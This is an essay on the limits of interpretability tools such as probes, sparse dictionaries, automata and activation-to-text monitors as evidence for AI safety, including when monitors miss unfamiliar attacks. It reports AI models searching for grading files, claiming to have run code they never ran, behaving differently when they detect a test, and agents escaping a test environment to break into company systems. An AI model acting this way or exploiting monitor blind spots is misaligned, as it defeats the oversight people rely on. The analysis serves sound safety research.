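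In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) derive a limit of this kind for a very restricted transformer with one layer, a single attention head, no MLP and no information about word order. Its output depends only on the last token and on how often each token occurs, so it can't tell "Anna thanked Tom and" from "Tom thanked Anna and".

The argument has two parts. First, attention computes a weighted average over the tokens so far, and a recurrent network can compute the same average by updating the average and the total weight at each token. (The paper's formula divides by the total weight one time too many, but removing the extra division fixes it.) Second, Agarwal and colleagues take all strings up to some length limit, join every pair of them, and record the recurrent network's output for each joined pair in a table. They approximate the table with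 a simpler one, from which standard formulas produce an automaton. For every string up to the length limit, the automaton's error is at most proportional to the error of that approximation.

The paper has no bound for individual strings longer than the length limit, so it can limit the total error only by assuming that such strings are rare. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary use, but an attacker can write a longer prompt.

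The table also grows exponentially with the length limit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of two tokens, it would have about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. Agarwal and colleagues say such obstacles have kept them from trying the method on real transformers.

They also propose a statistical test of whether a language model's outputs follow nearly the same distribution as a given automaton. Passing it could justify using the automaton as a surrogate, though the number of samples needed again grows exponentially with length. As stated, the test accepts if the distance between the distributions is below a threshold and rejects if it is above. No finite sample can reliably decide this when the distance is very close to the threshold, so a working version would need a gap between the distances it accepts and those it rejects.

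### Turning an explanation into a proof

Compact proofs start from an explanation of how a model works and use it to prove how often the model is right. Gross and colleagues introduced them in 2024, using one-layer transformers that find the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs (64⁴). Running the model on all of them would prove its accuracy, but a shorter proof can use the attention head's behaviour, which is to focus on the largest number and copy it to the output. From the weights, a researcher can calculate how strongly this favours the right answer and how much the rest of the model could interfere.

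A compact proof allows for the most harmful effect the omitted parts of a model could have, so, unlike a circuit test, it doesn't need to substitute anything for them. Suppose the explained part of the model gives the right answer a lead of 5 logits, and ten unexplained terms can each reduce that lead by up to 0.3. The lead is then at least 2, and the proof succeeds. With 100 such terms, the worst case is a lead of −25 and the proof fails, even if the terms nearly cancel out on every real input.

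Gross and colleagues identified this build-up of small unexplained errors as a key obstacle to proving bounds for larger models. They also found that more faithful explanations led to tighter bounds, so the tightness of a bound is a useful test of an explanation.

The approach seems to have scaled only modestly since then. A 2025 study applied it to networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. Its proof ran three times as fast as checking every input, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. In both studies, testing every input was possible. A language model has far too many possible inputs for that, so a compact proof would be much more valuable. But the proof would also have to put an upper bound on the combined effect of far more unexplained terms.

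## Which safety conclusions survive a change in the inputs or the model?

Researchers can't yet prove how large language models behave on every possible input, so safety conclusions about them usually rest on surrogates that have been tested but can't be guaranteed. Some of these conclusions hold up much better than others, depending largely on how many untested cases they cover and whether the surrogate's default in those cases is to raise an alarm or to indicate no problem.

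### Four kinds of conclusion

| Conclusion | Default it rests on | Shift that breaks it | Check that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This mechanism is at work on these inputs" | The values that replace the omitted components | Retraining the model | Repeat the test on the same inputs with other substitutes, and on the new model |
| "Removing this part removes the behaviour" | The value that replaces the part, and the assumption that nothing else takes over | Inputs on which another route produces the behaviour | Remove the part on new inputs and look for the behaviour |
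| "A low score means the input is safe" | Zero weight on directions that never varied in training, or no latent for an unlearned concept | A new kind of harm, or a general drop in scores | Count the misses on labelled examples of the new kind |
| "The model never does X" | The rule that fills in every untested case | Any input that triggers X | Search for a counterexample; only a proof can confirm the claim |

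A claim about a mechanism on specific inputs is the safest, because new inputs can't contradict it. It can still be wrong from the start if the surrogate obscures part of that mechanism, and it may stop being true when developers retrain the model. But such a claim is often enough for investigating an incident, where people want to know what happened in one transcript.

A claim about what happens when part of a model is removed covers only the inputs tested with that part removed. Suppose a developer disables the latents that seem to produce instructions for making weapons, and the model stops giving such instructions on 500 test prompts. Other components might still produce them when the prompt is in another language.

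Tests can't prove that a model never does X, no matter how many it passes, because the claim covers every possible input. A single counterexample would disprove it, and a surrogate can help find one, as long as someone checks each candidate on the model itself.

The claim that low-scoring requests are safe can look well supported even when the probe misses most harmful ones. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful. A probe that catches 90 leaves 10 among the low scores, while a probe that catches 20 leaves 80. In both cases, more than 99.99% of low-scoring requests are safe, because harmful requests are rare. The developer needs labelled harmful examples to tell the two probes apart.

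The share of harmful requests a probe catches can vary widely between datasets. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for four language models on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests contain the same alarming words. At thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another dataset, OR-Bench, because they gave those prompts lower scores. In the example above, that would mean 66 to 81 misses instead of 10.

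### Which way does the default err?

A surrogate's default for cases it has no information about can cause false alarms or false reassurance. An automaton that rejects every unrecorded transition raises an alarm about anything new, including harmless things. A dictionary with no latent for forgery shows no label for forgery, and people may take that as a sign of safety. This second error is more likely to go unnoticed, because a missing label gives nobody a reason to investigate, as an alarm would.

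The direction also depends on how people use the surrogate:

| Surrogate | When it raises an alarm | What usually happens in an unseen case | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton of normal behaviour | It rejects a sequence | Rejection | Towards alarm |
| Automaton of known attacks | It accepts a sequence | Rejection | Towards safety |
| Dictionary, harmful latents | One of them fires | None fires, or a neighbour does | Mostly towards safety |
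| Dictionary, leftover error | The leftover is large | Often a larger leftover, but not always | Mostly towards alarm |
| Probe | The score passes a threshold | Familiar cues decide | Either |
| Mean-ablated circuit | It predicts a bad output | It predicts the usual output | Towards safety, if the usual output is safe |

The two automata have the same default but make opposite errors, because one flags anything not listed as normal and the other passes anything not listed as dangerous. Most probes and labelled latents resemble the second, because researchers build or select them to recognise particular kinds of harm.

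A probe can miss a new kind of attack written in friendly language, or flag a harmless question that contains threatening words.

### The cost of erring towards alarm

The simplest way to make a probe more cautious is to lower its threshold. Let p be the probability that an input is harmful, M the cost of missing a harmful input, and F the cost of a false alarm. Flagging the input is worthwhile if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as:

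p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should flag anything with a probability above 0.1%. But this rule works only if the probability is accurate, and on an unfamiliar input the probe's estimate reflects a default assumption.

Lowering the threshold also can't make up for information the probe ignores. Suppose a probe ignores the features that make a new kind of attack harmful, and the attacks otherwise look like ordinary requests. Both will then have the same distribution of scores, so a threshold low enough to catch 90% of the attacks will also flag 90% of ordinary requests.

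When the scores do carry some information, false positives mainly affect people with legitimate questions about sensitive subjects. Tsatsos found that at the natural threshold, a score of zero, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, such as a request for tips on staying healthy. But they also flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. A lower threshold would catch more toxic prompts but also block more of these benign ones.

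Rejecting everything new can be even worse. When Cho and colleagues replayed agent traces through automata built from other collections, an alarm for every transition missing from the automaton would have gone off at about half the steps or more. Such an alarm would be useless for an agent that often gets new tools.

Companies accept some false alarms when the harm could be severe. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that the safeguards on Fable 5 sometimes catch harmless requests and trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, describes a wider safety margin for cybersecurity, so the classifiers will continue to block some benign uses. These classifiers may not be surrogates in the sense used here, but the same trade-off applies to them.

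How much harm a false alarm does also depends on what happens next. Fable 5 passes many flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer. The system card for Fable 5.1 reports that this kind of fallback slightly worsened several measures of behaviour because the older models were less well aligned, though they were also less capable of giving dangerous help.

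### A new model with an old dictionary

Developers often replace a model within months. A surrogate fitted only to the old model's activations will still produce outputs when someone applies it to the new model.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested sparse dictionaries after a change of model. They used six base models (models trained only to continue text) from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each one, they trained Top-K dictionaries with 65,536 latents on its activations for web text. They then applied these dictionaries to the corresponding chat model, which the developer had made by training the base model further (post-training).

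The dictionaries transferred well by the usual measure, the variance they fail to explain. That variance rose by about 5% when the text changed from web pages to conversations, and by another 2% to 3% when the chat model replaced the base model. The dictionaries were about 9% worse than ones trained on the chat models themselves. The Qwen dictionaries lost very little, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data.

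The base and chat models often activated different latents on the same words. Galichin and colleagues ran both models on identical web text and selected the tokens where their activations differed most (cosine similarity below 0.9), about 13% to 17% of all tokens. For each of these tokens, they divided the number of latents active in both models by the number active in either, and got between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active latents per activation, that means the two models shared roughly 18 to 67.

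Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. They argue that post-training mostly changes when existing features are active and adds few new ones. The overlap figures alone don't show that any label has become wrong. Some of the difference may come from weak latents that swapped places near the Top-K cutoff.

Their experiment on refusals is more worrying. In Gemma 2 2B, they ranked the latents by how much more strongly each fired on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once in the base model and once in the chat model. The two top-64 lists shared only five latents. They then used each set of 64 to approximate the chat model's refusal direction and removed that approximation from the chat model's activations. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10% with the latents chosen on the chat model, but only to about 70% with those chosen on the base model.

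A team that chose its latents on the base model would therefore be monitoring mostly the wrong ones in the chat model. The team would be unlikely to notice this from the reconstruction error, because the dictionary still reconstructs activations nearly as well. Some of the mismatch may come from formatting, since the chat model received each instruction in its usual conversation format and the base model received it in a plainer one. The mismatch may also be smaller between two versions of a chat model, which usually differ less than a base model and a chat model do.

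### Reusing a probe

Probes have done better in the same kind of test. Tsatsos trained each probe on a base model and applied it unchanged to two successors. These were the developer's chat model and a distilled reasoning model, which was further trained on solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. On XSTest, the probes' AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models and changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors. On OR-Bench, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

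This happened even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. A probe measures only the part of an activation that lies along its weights. If the two classes form round clouds of equal size and the direction between them rotates away from the weights by an angle θ, the probe keeps a fraction cos θ of their separation, which is 87% at 30 degrees. A 30-degree rotation would therefore lower an AUROC of 0.90 only to about 0.87, while an 80-degree rotation would lower it to about 0.59.

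In the distilled models, the probes kept between 88% and 98% of the separation, more than this formula predicts. Tsatsos suggests that the activations rotated partly into directions that don't affect the probes' output. The rotation angle did not predict the change in AUROC, so a developer should test a reused probe on labelled prompts rather than rely on the angle.

Even if a probe still ranks prompts well after the model changes, its old threshold may no longer work. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models. False alarms increased here, but they might not on other models.

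The study covers only one method of distillation and models with up to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos also points to earlier exceptions. A dictionary for the first version of Gemma 2B reconstructed its chat model's activations poorly. Directions for detecting sleeper agents (models trained to misbehave after a trigger) worked well across models with the same base but not across different bases.

Even if a probe still works, the new model may use the information differently. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with the models' own answers in six base models and their post-trained versions. In one task, the models judged whether statements were true, including negated statements. Probes could read the truth almost perfectly in every model, but the answers of several base models did not reflect it until post-training corrected them. In another task, the models judged whether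 German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes again separated the two classes well, but post-training made the models' answers worse on average.

Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments about news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but became systematically wrong on chat messages. The results of probes on the activations at the text itself changed little, so a developer who checked only those probes would have had no warning that the answers on chat messages had reversed.

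Position in the prompt also mattered: probes carried over between base and post-trained models with little loss when they read activations at the text, but only partly when they read the position where the answer forms. This complicates safety monitoring, because activations near the answer may better predict what the model will do. Successful transfer shows that the information is still present, but researchers have to intervene on the new model to show that it still uses the information in the same way.

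### How laboratories use these tools

Laboratories face the same problem during training, because the model keeps changing while they study it. For Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card appeared in April 2026, Anthropic trained a sparse dictionary on one post-training snapshot. Anthropic identified latents for a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and added other latents found during investigations.

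Anthropic then sampled transcripts during post-training and flagged those in which a latent's peak activation was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts, and people reviewed the most concerning ones. In one transcript, a latent labelled "strategic manipulation" fired while the model searched for files containing the grading criteria for its task.

The monitoring has no separate alarm for a concept that is not on the list, and the 1% cutoff roughly fixes how many transcripts each latent flags, regardless of how many are dangerous. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the card, adds that the dictionaries may be too small to capture every relevant feature and that a feature's effects can change during post-training. Anthropic also notes that it analysed various early versions, so the behaviour it describes may not represent the final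 model.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that turns activations into text. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward faithful explanations.

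This tool gives especially little sign when an activation is unfamiliar, because it can write a fluent description of any activation. Anthropic warns that the descriptions may contain invented details, and it treats a concept as well supported if the descriptions mention it consistently, especially at several positions in the text. Repetition helps rule out random inventions, but if the tool misdescribes a whole class of unfamiliar activations in the same way, that mistake will recur too.

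Anthropic gave the tool to a Claude-based investigator to examine Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. In one coding session, Mythos 5.1 could not run code, but its output described what happened "in my runs". The tool's descriptions indicated that the model's activations encoded the fact that it had never run anything. Anthropic found several such patterns and judged that none was a significant misalignment concern.

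The investigator based that judgement on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and all the activations came from an early snapshot of the model. The results are good evidence about those transcripts, but weaker evidence about the final model or about conversations that looked normal. Anthropic acknowledges that its assessments "may be fooled by a sufficiently clever model". It also reports that its monitoring found no sandbagging, overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception, but this finding covers only the conversations it monitored and doesn't show that the model never does these things.

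The model may also be able to tell audits from ordinary use. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum user cheema (2026) discusses the system card for the next version, Mythos 5.2. Reviewers with interpretability tools found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without one, it is hard to say how far good behaviour in an audit carries over to conversations that don't look like tests.

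Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand models fully to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Beyond audits, Anthropic now uses tools that translate activations into text as the basis of monitors it runs in production, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

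Some important investigations have relied on text alone. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) found no mention of activations or interpretability in OpenAI's report or the one by METR, an evaluation organisation. The outside investigators had about 1,300 transcripts but could not query the main model involved.

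### A useful layer or false assurance?

Supporters of imperfect surrogates argue that the alternatives are also imperfect and may be getting worse. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text may miss more. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

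They can also point to practical results. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the activation-to-text tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported these findings with independent methods. On a benchmark where AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, those with the tool did better than those without it.

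*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar shift by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring progress with experiments. This approach doesn't require a complete explanation of the model. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence.

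The opposing argument is that surrogates are least reliable on the inputs that matter most, and that a reassuring score may make people less careful. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues found that their probes failed on unfamiliar harmful prompts. In Tsatsos's results, the probes also missed most toxic prompts on OR-Bench at a threshold that had worked well on XSTest.

Some of the evidence for this view comes from people who build or recommend monitors. Henry quotes the DeepMind team's statement that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models and agents doing long tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) argues that effective monitoring can prevent harm, but warns that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could degrade.

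A hypothetical example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose there are 100 attacks, 90 familiar and 10 unfamiliar. Two monitors each miss 10% of the familiar attacks and 90% of the unfamiliar ones, and their mistakes are independent within each group.

| | Familiar attacks | Unfamiliar attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Missed by one monitor | 9 | 9 | 18 |
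| Missed by both monitors | 0.9 | 8.1 | 9 |

Adding the second monitor cuts missed attacks from 18 in 100 to nine, which is a good reason to use it. But about eight of those nine are unfamiliar attacks. Multiplying the two monitors' 18% miss rates, which assumes that all their mistakes are independent, would give about three misses instead of nine.

The benefit also depends on how the developer connects the monitors. In the example, both read every input. If the second reads only what the first passes on, as in the Gemini system and in Anthropic's review of flagged transcripts, it can't catch any of the 18 attacks that the first missed.

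The objection that surrogates give false assurance is therefore strongest when a low score replaces another check. A surrogate that only adds alarms may waste reviewers' time, but the other monitors will still stop whatever they would have stopped without it, unless people relax them because they trust the surrogate.
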